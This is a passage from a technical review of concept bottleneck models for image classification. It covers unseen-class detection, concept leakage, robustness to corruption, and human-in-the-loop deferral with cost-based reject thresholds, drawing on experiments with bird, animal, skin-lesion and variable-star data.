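Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared these methods with softmax entropy only on tabular data, where they withheld one class at a time:

| | AUROC | Unseen inputs rejected |
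|---|---|---|
| FERL | 77.7% | 36.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 77.4% | 31.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.4% | 30.7% |
| Isolation forest | 70.3% | 25.5% |
| Softmax entropy | 54.2% | 4.0% |

Entropy was barely better than guessing. At a threshold that rejects 5% of the known inputs, it rejected only 4% of the unseen ones. This is good evidence that the pattern of input values can reveal an unseen class that class probabilities miss. But the inputs were ordinary measurements, not the output of a concept detector. The image test had no entropy score for comparison and did not apply the distances to the internal features of a black-box model. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the result on AwA2 is due to the concepts and how much to the use of a distance.

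### Why birds are harder

The unseen birds resemble known birds much more closely than the unseen mammals resemble known mammals. A withheld sparrow usually has several close relatives among the 160 remaining species, while a withheld whale or bat has few or none among the 40 remaining mammals. CUB also has only about 59 photographs per species, compared with about 750 per animal in AwA2, so the detector has less training data and the typical pattern of each class is less certain.

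Errors in the concept values make small differences hard to see. Zhang and colleagues' detector was right about 94.9% of the concept values on CUB, which sounds accurate but leaves an average of 5.8 errors among 112 concepts. Suppose the errors are independent and a model flags any bird with more than ten mismatches with the most similar known species. The share of birds it flags then depends on how many concepts truly differ:

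| Concepts that differ from the known species | Birds flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 10 | 98% |

Real errors often occur together, for example when a branch hides half the bird. The model then makes many more than six errors on some known birds, so the threshold has to be higher and the model detects fewer new species.

Classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unseen ones. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the two abilities for black-box classifiers on standard image collections. The gap between birds and mammals fits this pattern, since the best label head in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's experiments correctly classified 71% of the birds and 96% of the mammals.

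Black-box classifiers have more freedom than CBMs to separate similar species. Bahavan and colleagues train a network to gather each class into a compact cluster far from the others, which leaves empty space where unseen classes can stand out. Adjusting the training of each example to how clearly it already stood out from competing classes improved their results by up to 4.7 points. In a CBM, two sparrows that share 110 of 112 concepts should have similar concept vectors, and a detector could move them apart only by giving values that no longer match the concepts' names. Distances on concept vectors gave an AUROC of about 70%, towards the lower end of the results that Vaze and colleagues and Bahavan and colleagues reported for black boxes on unseen birds. The studies used different networks and divided the species differently, so we cannot tell from these figures which approach is better,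 but we see no sign in them that concepts have an advantage on similar species.

### The limit set by shared concept patterns

The first row of the table on flagged birds shows a limit that a better distance measure cannot remove. Any score computed from the concept vector alone is the same for two images with the same concept values, whether it uses prototypes, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or FERL's residual. If an unseen species produces the same distribution of concept vectors as a known one, any threshold flags both equally often. A model that flags 5% of images of the known species will also flag 5% of images of the new one. The same applies to zebras and the okapi to which the detector assigns a zebra's concept values.

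A concept detector may produce different values for two classes even when their true concepts are the same. For example, it might give 0.98 for the yellow breast of a known warbler and 0.85 for that of a new one, because the shade is slightly unusual. A distance measure can pick up this difference, but the named concept does not explain it. Both birds have yellow breasts, so a reviewer who checks the flagged concept would find nothing wrong.

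Developers can lengthen the concept list, but they have to choose and annotate the concepts before they know which new species will appear, and each added concept adds its own detection errors. They can instead use information outside the concept vector, such as the redrawing error of a GlanceNet or the internal features of a black-box network. Either could reveal a new species with familiar concepts, but the reviewer would get a warning without a named reason.

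## Why concept values can mislead on unfamiliar inputs

A concept vector can reveal an unfamiliar pattern only if each value measures the property it is named after. A detector that predicts a bird's wing features from its head may assign a known species' wing features to a new species with a similar head. Image noise can also change hundreds of concept values at once. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from known classes, so conclusions about unseen classes are partly inference.

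### Leakage from detectors that never saw the class labels

Concept values can leak information about the class beyond what the concepts' names mean. Researchers first attributed this leakage to joint training, which lets the class labels influence the concept detector. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the odd-or-even experiment that it also occurs when the detector learns only the concepts, which in that case were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They traced the leakage to the direction in which the digit images vary most. Position along that direction predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the value for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with it. Even meaningless concepts, which they defined by random boundaries, leaked information.

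A soft concept value therefore partly records where an image lies among the training images. This could help a distance measure detect an unseen class, because the leaked information may be unusual even when the named properties are not. But it also makes the explanation less reliable. A stripes value of 0.7 might reflect the animal's body shape, and a reviewer who looks for faint stripes would find none.

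### Swapping detectors and label heads

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) test for leakage by training several CBMs independently on the same concepts, then connecting the detector of one to the label head of another. If "has stripes" means the same in both models, accuracy should drop only slightly. But if one detector has learned to output 0.7 for a tiger's stripes and 0.9 for a zebra's, the other model's head will handle these values incorrectly because it was not trained on that distinction.

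They first tried this on drawings of single coloured shapes, with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position, and five classes. They trained the CBMs jointly with three values of λ, the weight on the concept error. The averages, in percent, were:

| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concept values that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
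| 0.1 | 100 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

At λ = 0.01, the concept values were about as accurate as random guessing, but the models still classified almost every drawing correctly, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one detector with five label heads at once and hid a random 20% of the concept values from each head, so that a private code would have to work for all five. At λ = 0.1, this raised the accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6%, and adding a penalty for relying on poorly detected concepts raised it to 50.5%. Giving the concept labels more weight by setting λ to 1 worked far better than either, and is a simpler remedy for developers who have good concept labels.

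On CUB, with λ = 1, swapping lowered the average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. This is good evidence that the bird models had no private codes, but weaker evidence that they detect the right properties. The detectors all started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same photographs and labels, so they may have learned the same shortcuts. For example, if birds with visible wings always appear against a blue sky, every detector might use the sky as evidence of wings, and swapping would not lower accuracy.

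Comparing detectors that have learned different shortcuts can reveal an unreliable concept value. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors all gave "black wings" a value of at least 0.99, but their values for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The label head wrongly predicted a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Setting "grey legs" to the detectors' average removed more of the disagreement about the species than fixing almost any other concept in the experiment, so a reviewer would know to check the legs first. However, the ani was a known class, so the example doesn't show whether the detectors would also disagree about a new species.

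### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found evidence of a shortcut that the swap test would miss. CUB's cleaned labels match what the annotators recorded for the individual photograph in only about 82% of cases, so a detector that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82% on them. Actual detectors score about 95%, which suggests that they partly recognise the species and fill in its usual concepts. Part of the gap may be annotation error, since only one person marked each photograph.

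Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the annotators' records instead of the photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas CBMs often exceed 70%. The records are too noisy to treat 37.5% as a ceiling, but it is unclear where the CBMs' additional accuracy comes from.

To find out, they restricted how much of the photograph each concept value could depend on. They trained detectors on the cleaned concept labels alone, then fitted a linear label head to the resulting values:

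| Area behind each concept value | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy fell by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the concept values comes from outside a local patch. The experiment may overstate this somewhat, because the restricted detector made about 11 errors among 112 concepts instead of 5, which would lower species accuracy even if both detectors used the right parts of the bird. The networks also differed in more than patch size, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge.

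The patches indicate which part of the bird a concept value depends on. The highest-scoring patch was near the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts, where it was often on the head instead. A bird's head is good evidence of its species, and with the cleaned labels the species determines every concept. A high value for "white belly" may therefore mean that the bird has the head of a species with a white belly.

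This could be a serious problem for a new species with a familiar head and an unfamiliar tail. The detector might predict the known species' tail from the head, and the concept vector would match the known species almost perfectly. Saralajew and colleagues did not test unseen species, but this shortcut could be one reason distances between concept vectors detected unseen birds poorly.

Concept values may also barely change when something hides the relevant part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a concept embedding model (CEM) by blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a reviewer would see a new prediction with almost the same concept values as before.

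Training on the records for individual photographs reduces the shortcut. The 33-pixel detector then responded near the right part for 46% of body concepts, up from 18%, although it rarely did so for the tail (8%) or the legs (4%). This training also lowers accuracy. A jointly trained CBM identified 58.2% of the birds with the individual records, compared with 72.6% with the cleaned labels. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary when the concept list is incomplete, but they recommend that researchers identify the source of the additional accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

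### A concept that is not on the list

Even a perfect detector cannot report a property that is missing from its list. Stripes and hooves are enough to distinguish zebras, horses and tigers, so a developer has no reason to add spots. If a leopard then appears, the model has no value for spots, the leopard's most distinctive property, and may have to recognise it as new because it has neither stripes nor hooves. If a new class has the same listed concepts as a known one, the concept values don't show that it is new.

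A missing concept can also distort the values of the listed ones. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the label was whether at least two were present. They gave a jointly trained CBM only two of the three as concepts. A label head that receives the true values of two properties cannot determine the label when exactly one is present, which limits its AUROC to 87.5%. The CBM reached 99.9% because its two concept values also encoded information about the third property. Each value predicted the missing property with an AUROC of about 75%. Adding a spare, unnamed value to hold this information did not reliably help.

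With real photographs, models differ greatly in how much a short list affects them. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, removed most of the concepts from CUB and AwA2 and measured accuracy on known classes, in percent:

| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
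| Joint CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |

The black box does not use the concepts, so the small differences in its results are random variation. The CEM lost at most about 2 points because the list of numbers it uses for each concept also contains information beyond the named concepts. The nine remaining animal concepts included stripes, paws and flippers but not spots. A CEM can therefore classify 90% of the known animals correctly even when its concepts leave out a feature such as a leopard's spots.

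Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking for an inadequate concept list by comparing a label head that receives soft concept values with one that receives rounded values. If the soft values give much better accuracy, the list may lack something relevant to the task. However, this check can only find missing concepts that help distinguish the known classes. In the example of zebras, horses and tigers, the two heads could be equally accurate even though the list omits spots. Neither study withheld a class to measure how often a missing concept hides an unseen class.

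### Concept values that shift together

Noise, blur or a different instrument can change many concept values at once and make a known class look unfamiliar. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three CBMs built on the image-text network CLIP. They applied ten kinds of damage, such as fog, noise and missing pixels, to each photograph at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the concept with the highest standardised value changed in 82–91% of ImageNet photographs and 89–100% of CUB photographs, depending on the model. Accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78% to 16–29%.

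In DCBM, one of the models, the entropy of the concept values was not a useful warning sign. DCBM's concepts are groups of similar image crops, and a softmax makes the values of all 2,048 ImageNet concepts sum to one. The average value is therefore about 0.0005, and the differences between photographs are tiny. To make these differences usable, the model subtracts each concept's average from its value and divides the result by the concept's usual spread. In a photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's value from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After rescaling, the drop was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to an egret. Even at the highest level of damage, the entropy of DCBM's concept values changed by less than 0.001, because the values remained almost equal.

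Concept entropy can still be useful in other cases. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to bird photographs, the entropy of a CEM's concept probabilities rose clearly. A CEM computes each probability separately, so nothing forces the values to stay nearly equal. Developers should check whether their model's concept values respond to damaged inputs before relying on concept entropy as a warning.

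Zhang, Prasse and colleagues propose monitoring the order of the concepts instead of the size of their values. But they tested this by comparing each damaged photograph with a clean copy, which a working system would not have. The system would need another reference, such as the usual order for the predicted class, and images from an unseen class might depart from that order just as damaged ones do.

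They also found that some concepts are much more stable than others. Removing the least stable ones and retraining the label head improved accuracy at a medium level of damage by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, while removing the same number at random lowered it. Even with the largest gain, DCBM's accuracy was about 45% on damaged bird photographs, compared with about 75% on clean ones.

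### Variable stars in a second survey

A concept model for classifying variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, failed in a similar way even though it received its concepts as inputs and needed no detector to estimate them. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) used 12 quantities from the Gaia space mission's catalogue as concepts, including each star's period, colour and range of brightness. On Gaia data, the concept model classified 94.4% of stars correctly into six types, while a random forest (a large group of decision trees) with the same inputs reached 99.8%.

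Yin then tested both models on 240 stars from OGLE, another survey. The concept model assigned every star to one class. Its accuracy was 17.5%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, and the random forest's was 43.8%. When the concepts are the inputs, the concept model is a small neural network. The test therefore compares two kinds of classifier and gives little evidence about whether a concept layer makes a model more fragile. In another test, the network was less affected than the random forest by random noise in all the quantities. Its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 62.6%, while the random forest's fell from 99.9% to 30.6%.

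To find out what had changed, Yin used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the distribution of each quantity in the two surveys. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was 0.07 for the period, 0.75 for a measure of how the brightness rises and falls, 0.89 for an index of variability and 0.99 for the significance of the period. The significance differs so much because Yin's pipelines for the two surveys calculate it with different formulas, which was easy to discover because the quantity has a name.

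Replacing the shifted values did not restore accuracy. Yin replaced the three worst quantities with OGLE-derived values, and then all 12 with the typical OGLE values for each star's true class, but the model still performed no better than guessing. Yin concludes that the quantities have to be realigned together rather than one at a time. But the replacements also came from OGLE, so the label head still received numbers unlike those in its training data. Converting the OGLE measurements to Gaia's definitions and scales would be a fairer test of whether better concept values can restore the model's accuracy. Further training on 60% of the OGLE stars raised the concept model's accuracy to only 53.3%, compared with 96.3% for the random forest.

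The study tests changed conditions, not unseen classes, because both surveys contained the same six types of star. It also provides little support for using a CBM to diagnose such changes. The random forest used the same 12 quantities as the CBM, and anyone could compare their distributions without training a model, although Yin describes this comparison as impossible with a black-box model. A CBM does have an advantage when the inputs are images, because pixels are not named quantities. Even then, comparing distributions requires a batch of images, so it can reveal that a new camera has changed the data but not that a particular photograph shows an unseen class.

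### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that in many newer models, correcting concept values by hand helps much less on noisy images than on clean ones. They call this problem leakage poisoning and attribute it to the unnamed information that lets these models work with short concept lists.

A CEM computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. When a person marks stripes as present in a noisy image, the model uses only the "present" list. But it computed that list from the image, so the noise still reaches the label head. In a plain CBM, the correction replaces the concept's value with a constant, such as 1, so once a person has corrected every concept, the label head receives the same vector for a noisy image of a zebra as for a clean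 one.

Plain CBMs therefore avoid leakage poisoning, but they are less accurate when the concept list is short. To combine the advantages of both, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues developed MixCEM. It represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers, $\bar{c}_i$, which is the same for every image, plus an image-specific list, $r_i(x)$:

$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + (1 - H(p_i)) \, r_i(x)$$

There is one such sum for "present" and one for "absent". $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits, which ranges from 0 to 1. The image-specific part gets a weight of 0 when the probability is 0.5 (where the entropy is 1), 0.53 when it is 0.9, and 0.92 when it is 0.99. During training, MixCEM also predicts the class from the fixed lists alone, so that they remain useful when the image-specific part drops out.

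Without corrections, MixCEM was only slightly more robust than a CEM. On CUB with 22 concepts, both correctly identified about 74% of clean photographs, but with noise in 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. The difference was larger after corrections. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank the photographs to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM's accuracy was up to 20 points higher than the CEM's.

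They also compared each model with a classifier given only the corrected concepts. A model that does worse than this classifier would be more accurate if it ignored the image. MixCEM usually matched or beat the classifier on noisy images, and no other model that uses unnamed information did so as consistently. MixCEM did worse than the classifier on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on a collection of faces, probably because the concept labels in both are unreliable.

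MixCEM's developers acknowledge two limits. A person cannot correct a concept that noise has made unrecognisable, and with short concept lists, corrections do not always restore the accuracy achieved on clean images. Unseen classes could pose a third problem, because MixCEM reduces the image-specific part only when the detector is uncertain. Noise tends to make the detector uncertain, but it might still give a leopard's spots 0.99 for "has stripes". MixCEM would then keep 92% of the image-specific information, even if a person corrected the value. All the experiments used the same classes as in training, with shifts such as noise, blur and changed backgrounds.

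Correcting concept values can help less than expected even in a model without these extra lists. Yin also trained a CBM that estimates the 12 quantities from a star's brightness record, and it classified 92.9% of stars correctly. Adding noise to the estimates lowered this to 52.7%, and replacing all of them with the true values raised it only to 68.5%. The noise has no effect once every estimate is replaced, so 68.5% is the label head's accuracy on true values. The label head had learned from the detector's estimates, which often differed from the true quantities. Independent training avoids this mismatch by training the label head on the true concepts.

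Developers sometimes correct the model itself by deleting a concept that it uses as a shortcut, but this helps only if the label head has also learned to use better evidence. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test in which photographs of beds mostly included cats during training and dogs afterwards. Deleting the "cat" concept left a CBM with a linear label head unable to recognise any of the beds, while one with a non-linear head still recognised 82% of them.

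Correcting a concept value cannot produce the right label for an unseen class, but it can reveal that the class is new. Suppose the detector gives a leopard 0.9 for stripes and 0 for hooves. Its concept vector is only 0.1 from the tiger prototype, (1, 0), so the animal looks like an ordinary tiger. If a person changes the stripes value to 0, the distance rises to 1, and with the earlier threshold of 0.6 the leopard no longer matches any known class. The label head may still output "tiger", so the model has to repeat the distance check after the correction.

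## Sending uncertain cases to a person

An uncertainty score has no effect until a developer sets the threshold at which the model abstains and arranges for someone to review those cases. With a CBM, unlike an ordinary black box, a person can answer a question about a single concept and let the model finish the case. This can save expert time on known classes, but on an unseen class, a truthful answer can lead the model to make a confident wrong prediction when it was right to abstain.

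### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule compares the score with a threshold. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.98 on 60 photographs, 0.85 on 25 and 0.60 on 15. A higher threshold lowers coverage, but it also lowers the error rate among the cases that the model decides:

| Model decides above | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
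| 0.5 | 100% | 11.0% | 10.95 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 5.8% | 7.95 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 2.0% | 9.20 |

The last column adds 1 for each expected mistake and 0.2 for each case sent to a person. With these weights, 0.8 gives the lowest total of the three thresholds.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for this trade-off. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *c*, the model should abstain when its largest class probability is at most 1 − *c*. Classifying the case has an expected loss of one minus that probability, so it is worthwhile only if this is less than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and *c* = 0.2, it is enough to know that the largest probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Developers who cannot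 choose a value for *c* can instead fix the error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for each case.

Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may help with known classes, but an unseen class has no threshold of its own.

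Class probabilities are also valid only if the true class is on the model's list. If there is a chance *u* that it is not, a 90% probability of "tiger" falls to 0.9 × (1 − *u*). With *c* = 0.2, the model should abstain once *u* exceeds 11%. The rule still works, but it requires an estimate of *u*, which the class probabilities do not provide.

A threshold tuned on known classes can fix the share of known cases that the model accepts, but not the share of unseen cases, which could be anything from none to all. Suppose ten leopards join the 100 photographs above, and the model gives six of them a probability of at least 0.85 for some known class. At the threshold of 0.8, the model now decides 91 cases, and its expected error rate rises from 5.8% to 12.0%, which the developer could not have predicted from the validation data.

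### Conceptual safeguards

The conceptual safeguard developed by Joren and colleagues adds a threshold to a CBM and uses human answers about concepts to recover some of the lost coverage. For a two-class task such as "melanoma or not", it works as follows:

1. The concept detector gives each concept a probability.
2. The safeguard averages the label head's predictions over the possible concept vectors, so doubt about the concepts lowers confidence in the label.
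3. It answers "yes" if the resulting probability is above 1 − τ, "no" if it is below τ, and abstains in between.
4. Among the abstentions, it selects the concepts that a person should check.
5. Each answer replaces the concept's probability with 0 or 1, and the safeguard repeats steps 2 and 3.

In Joren and colleagues' illustration, the detector estimates a 70% probability that a skin lesion has dots and a 30% probability that it has irregular blood vessels. The probability of melanoma is 62%, below the required 90%, so the safeguard abstains. An expert then finds that the lesion has dots but no irregular vessels. This raises the probability of melanoma to 95%, so the model can answer.

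To choose the concepts, the safeguard estimates how much each answer would change the prediction. If *q* is the probability of a concept, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the label probabilities with the concept present and absent, the gain is

$$\text{Gain} = q(1-q)\,(f_1 - f_0)^2$$

The gain is high only for a concept that is both uncertain and important to the label. Take the earlier label head for zebras, horses and tigers, and use its zebra probability to decide between "zebra" and "not a zebra", with τ = 0.1. A photograph has a 60% probability of stripes and a 95% probability of hooves, which gives a 56% probability of zebra:

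| Concept to check | Zebra if present | Zebra if absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 91.7% | 1.8% | 0.194 |
| Hooves | 58.6% | 1.4% | 0.016 |

Checking the stripes has over 12 times the gain of checking the hooves, and either answer would let the model decide. Checking the hooves would probably show that they are present, in which case the model still couldn't decide.

The safeguard ranks all pairs of cases and concepts and works down the list until the budget runs out. Some concepts can use more of the budget than others. Joren and colleagues note that a non-expert may be able to confirm a red wing, while naming a red-faced cormorant may require an expert. The procedure calculates the gains before anyone answers, so a person can work through the questions in a batch, but one answer may make the next question about the same photograph unnecessary.

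Joren and colleagues tested a budget that let a person check concepts in 20% of the cases. With τ = 0.05, which guarantees 95% accuracy if the probabilities are calibrated, coverage in percent was:

| Task | Black box, no help | CBM without averaging, random checks | Safeguard, no help | Safeguard, selected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler or not | 86.0 | 30.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Flycatcher or not | 0 | 46.2 | 0 | 84.6 |
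| Melanoma or not | 0 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 52.9 |
| Skin cancer or not | 0 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |

Once a person had checked selected concepts, the safeguard could decide more than half of the melanoma cases, up from 4.3%. For flycatchers, when the concepts to check were picked at random, averaging raised coverage from 46.2% to 63.5%, and choosing them by their gain raised it further to 84.6%. Joren and colleagues also report better accuracy on the decided cases than their baselines. But the safeguard decided no skin cancer cases at this threshold, and for warblers the black box reached nearly the same coverage without human help.

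The exact figures are uncertain. Flycatcher coverage was 100% with a 10% budget, 84.6% with 20% and 100% again with 50%, although more checking should generally help. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 photographs, in which the difference is eight photographs. Joren and colleagues also replaced each checked concept with its dataset label, which assumes that people never make mistakes.

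The tests included no unseen classes, and two-class tasks partly hide the problem because an unseen class can still have a correct label. In a "warbler or not" task, the correct label for a new species of sparrow is "not a warbler". A skin disease missing from training is likewise "not melanoma", but that answer could falsely reassure a patient who needs treatment for something else. Even when a correct label exists, the accuracy guarantee depends on calibration, which may fail on images unlike the training data.

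The safeguard also checks concepts only after the model abstains. If the detector assigns a 99% probability to stripes on a leopard and the model confidently answers "tiger", nobody will check the stripes prediction. Even if the model did abstain, the factor *q*(1 − *q*) would be 0.0099, so stripes would rank low on the list.

### Models that abstain on concepts

A model can also abstain on its concept values while still predicting a class. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) presents such a model, the Sidecar CBM, for data in which many images have no concept labels. Its detector predicts the concepts and, separately, the class. If the highest concept probability is at least 0.75, the label head predicts the class from the concepts. Otherwise the model withholds the whole concept vector and outputs the detector's class prediction without an explanation.

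One test asked whether a small photograph showed something alive, with ten kinds of object and animal as the concepts. As Lockhart and colleagues removed more concept labels from the training data, the results, in percent, were:

| Concept labels removed | Standard CBM accuracy | Sidecar CBM accuracy | Sidecar predictions with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 96.4 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 87.6 | 95.9 | 42.3 |
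| 50% | 84.3 | 95.6 | 11.0 |
| 75% | 50.4 | 95.5 | 0.5 |

With 75% of the labels removed, the Sidecar CBM was in effect a black box, and it matched the 95.4% accuracy of a network trained to predict the class directly. The lack of an explanation for a prediction could still serve as a warning, and Lockhart and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to rely on that prediction.

This design is poorly suited to unseen classes. An animal with none of the listed concepts would trigger the switch, but the model would then choose a known class by a route that nobody can inspect. The rule also uses only the highest concept probability. With a list of 112 bird concepts, one obvious feature, such as a black eye, would be enough to pass the test even if every other concept were uncertain. A developer could have the switch send cases to a person instead, but would then need a stricter test for long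 lists.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a model abstain on single concepts. Every concept, and the class label, has an extra output that means "ask a person". Training uses recorded human answers, so the model can learn where people do better than it does. The objective counts 1 for a wrong answer from either the model or the person and adds a penalty λ for each request. Asking is worthwhile only if the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than λ. For example, if the model is wrong about partly hidden tails 25% of the time, people are wrong 20% of the time and λ is 0.1, the model should answer by itself. This refines Chow's rule, which treats the penalty for abstaining as fixed.

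In one example, a photograph of a sparrow, the model requested human answers on five of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible and its bill was not clearly cone-shaped. Some of the answers were wrong, but they still corrected the predicted species. The reviewer also knew from the requests where to look. However, the model learned when to make requests by training only on known classes, so there is no reason to assume that it would request the right features for a new species.

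A third approach leaves out uncertain concepts without asking anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2025) modifies a model that uses one concept at a time until it is confident of the class, so that it skips concepts whose values are too uncertain. One version skips concepts with probabilities between about 0.37 and 0.63. Another estimates uncertainty from repeated runs with dropout. On a set of 200 skin images, this second version raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.1% and reduced the average number of concepts used from 8.0 to 6.3. On breast ultrasound images, it used slightly more concepts than the original model.

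Skipping an uncertain concept makes sense when a hair covers part of a mole, but on an unseen class it could discard the only warning that the class is new. If the detector is unsure about a leopard's coat because it has never seen spots, a model that skips the coat will classify the animal from its paws and claws, which look like a tiger's.

### When a correct answer produces a wrong label

If a person is asked only "is this animal striped?", the model still assigns the label, so the result must be a class on its list. Asking the person "what is this animal?" allows an answer that the model cannot give.

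Suppose the photograph with a 60% probability of stripes and a 95% probability of hooves shows an okapi, which has striped legs. The model gives "zebra" a 56% probability and abstains. A zoologist who received the whole case would probably recognise the okapi. But the safeguard sends a person only the question of whether the animal has stripes. The truthful answer is yes, which raises the probability of "zebra" to 91.7%. The model then labels the okapi a zebra and closes the case.

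The error in this example comes from assuming that, once the concepts are certain, the only uncertainty left is among the known classes, and not from a mistake about any concept. Repeating the distance check after the answer would not help, because the okapi and the zebra have the same pattern.

Pugnana and colleagues provide evidence of the same limit on known classes. They tested their model on CIFAR-10 photographs with a list of concepts that could not separate some classes, such as deer and cats. They assumed perfect human answers about the concepts, used real people's answers for the classes, and set the cost of asking to zero:

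| What the model can pass to a person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Class label only | 91.9% |
| Both | 98.4% |

Perfect answers about the concepts were not enough, because the concepts did not include the information that separates a deer from a cat. With both options, the model still decided 82% of the labels by itself. Unseen classes make this problem harder, because even a complete description of the animal would not add its class to the labels the model can choose.

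A practical system should send the whole case to a person if the concept vector is far from every known pattern. If only one concept is uncertain, the system can reasonably ask about that concept, but the reviewer should see the whole photograph and be able to answer "none of the listed classes". Providing that option takes little effort when the reviewer knows the subject. It offers less protection if the developer saves money by sending concept questions to people who can recognise stripes but not an okapi.

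### The workload when unseen classes are rare

Suppose a clinic or a wildlife survey receives 1,000 cases, of which 10 belong to unseen classes. The detector flags 5% of the known cases. For the share of unseen cases that it flags, take 57.2% and 13.6%, the best results for mammals and birds in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's experiments with withheld classes. The expected numbers are:

| | 57.2% detection (mammals) | 13.6% detection (birds) |
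|---|---|---|
| Known cases flagged | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Unseen cases flagged | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Unseen cases missed | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Share of flags that are unseen cases | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Reviews per unseen case found | 9.7 | 37.4 |

At the higher rate, a reviewer examines about 55 cases and finds about six from unseen classes, or roughly one in ten. At the lower rate, the reviewer examines about 51 cases and finds one or two. Reviewing the same number of cases at random would find about half a case on average. The mammal detector is therefore about ten times as efficient as random review, and the bird detector is less than three times as efficient.

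The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common unseen classes are. At the higher detection rate, 56% of the flags would be right if 100 of the 1,000 cases came from unseen classes, but only about 1% would be if just one case did.

Chow's way of weighing costs can help decide whether the reviews are worthwhile. Reviewing the flagged mammals is worthwhile if missing an unseen class costs at least 9.7 times as much as a review, and for the birds the threshold is 37 times. These figures ignore any mistakes on known classes that the reviewer also catches. Missing a cancer would easily justify either workload, but misnaming a sparrow in a holiday photograph would not.

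A lower threshold catches more unseen cases, but the number of known cases it flags rises quickly. In the same mammal experiments, catching 95% of the unseen animals with the nearest-neighbour distance meant flagging 54% of the known ones. The reviewer would have to examine almost 550 of the 1,000 cases to find nine or ten unseen animals.

The 5% false-alarm rate also depends on new cases from known classes resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' prototype model was supposed to reject about 5% of known birds but rejected 53%, which would add almost 480 reviews here. A developer should monitor the number of flags, because a sudden rise may be due to a change in a camera rather than the arrival of new species.

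### People are uncertain about concepts too

Conceptual safeguards assume the reviewer's answer is correct. Collins and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 89 people recruited online to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or bill shape, participants chose the plausible options and gave each a probability. This produced 4,984 sets of answers.

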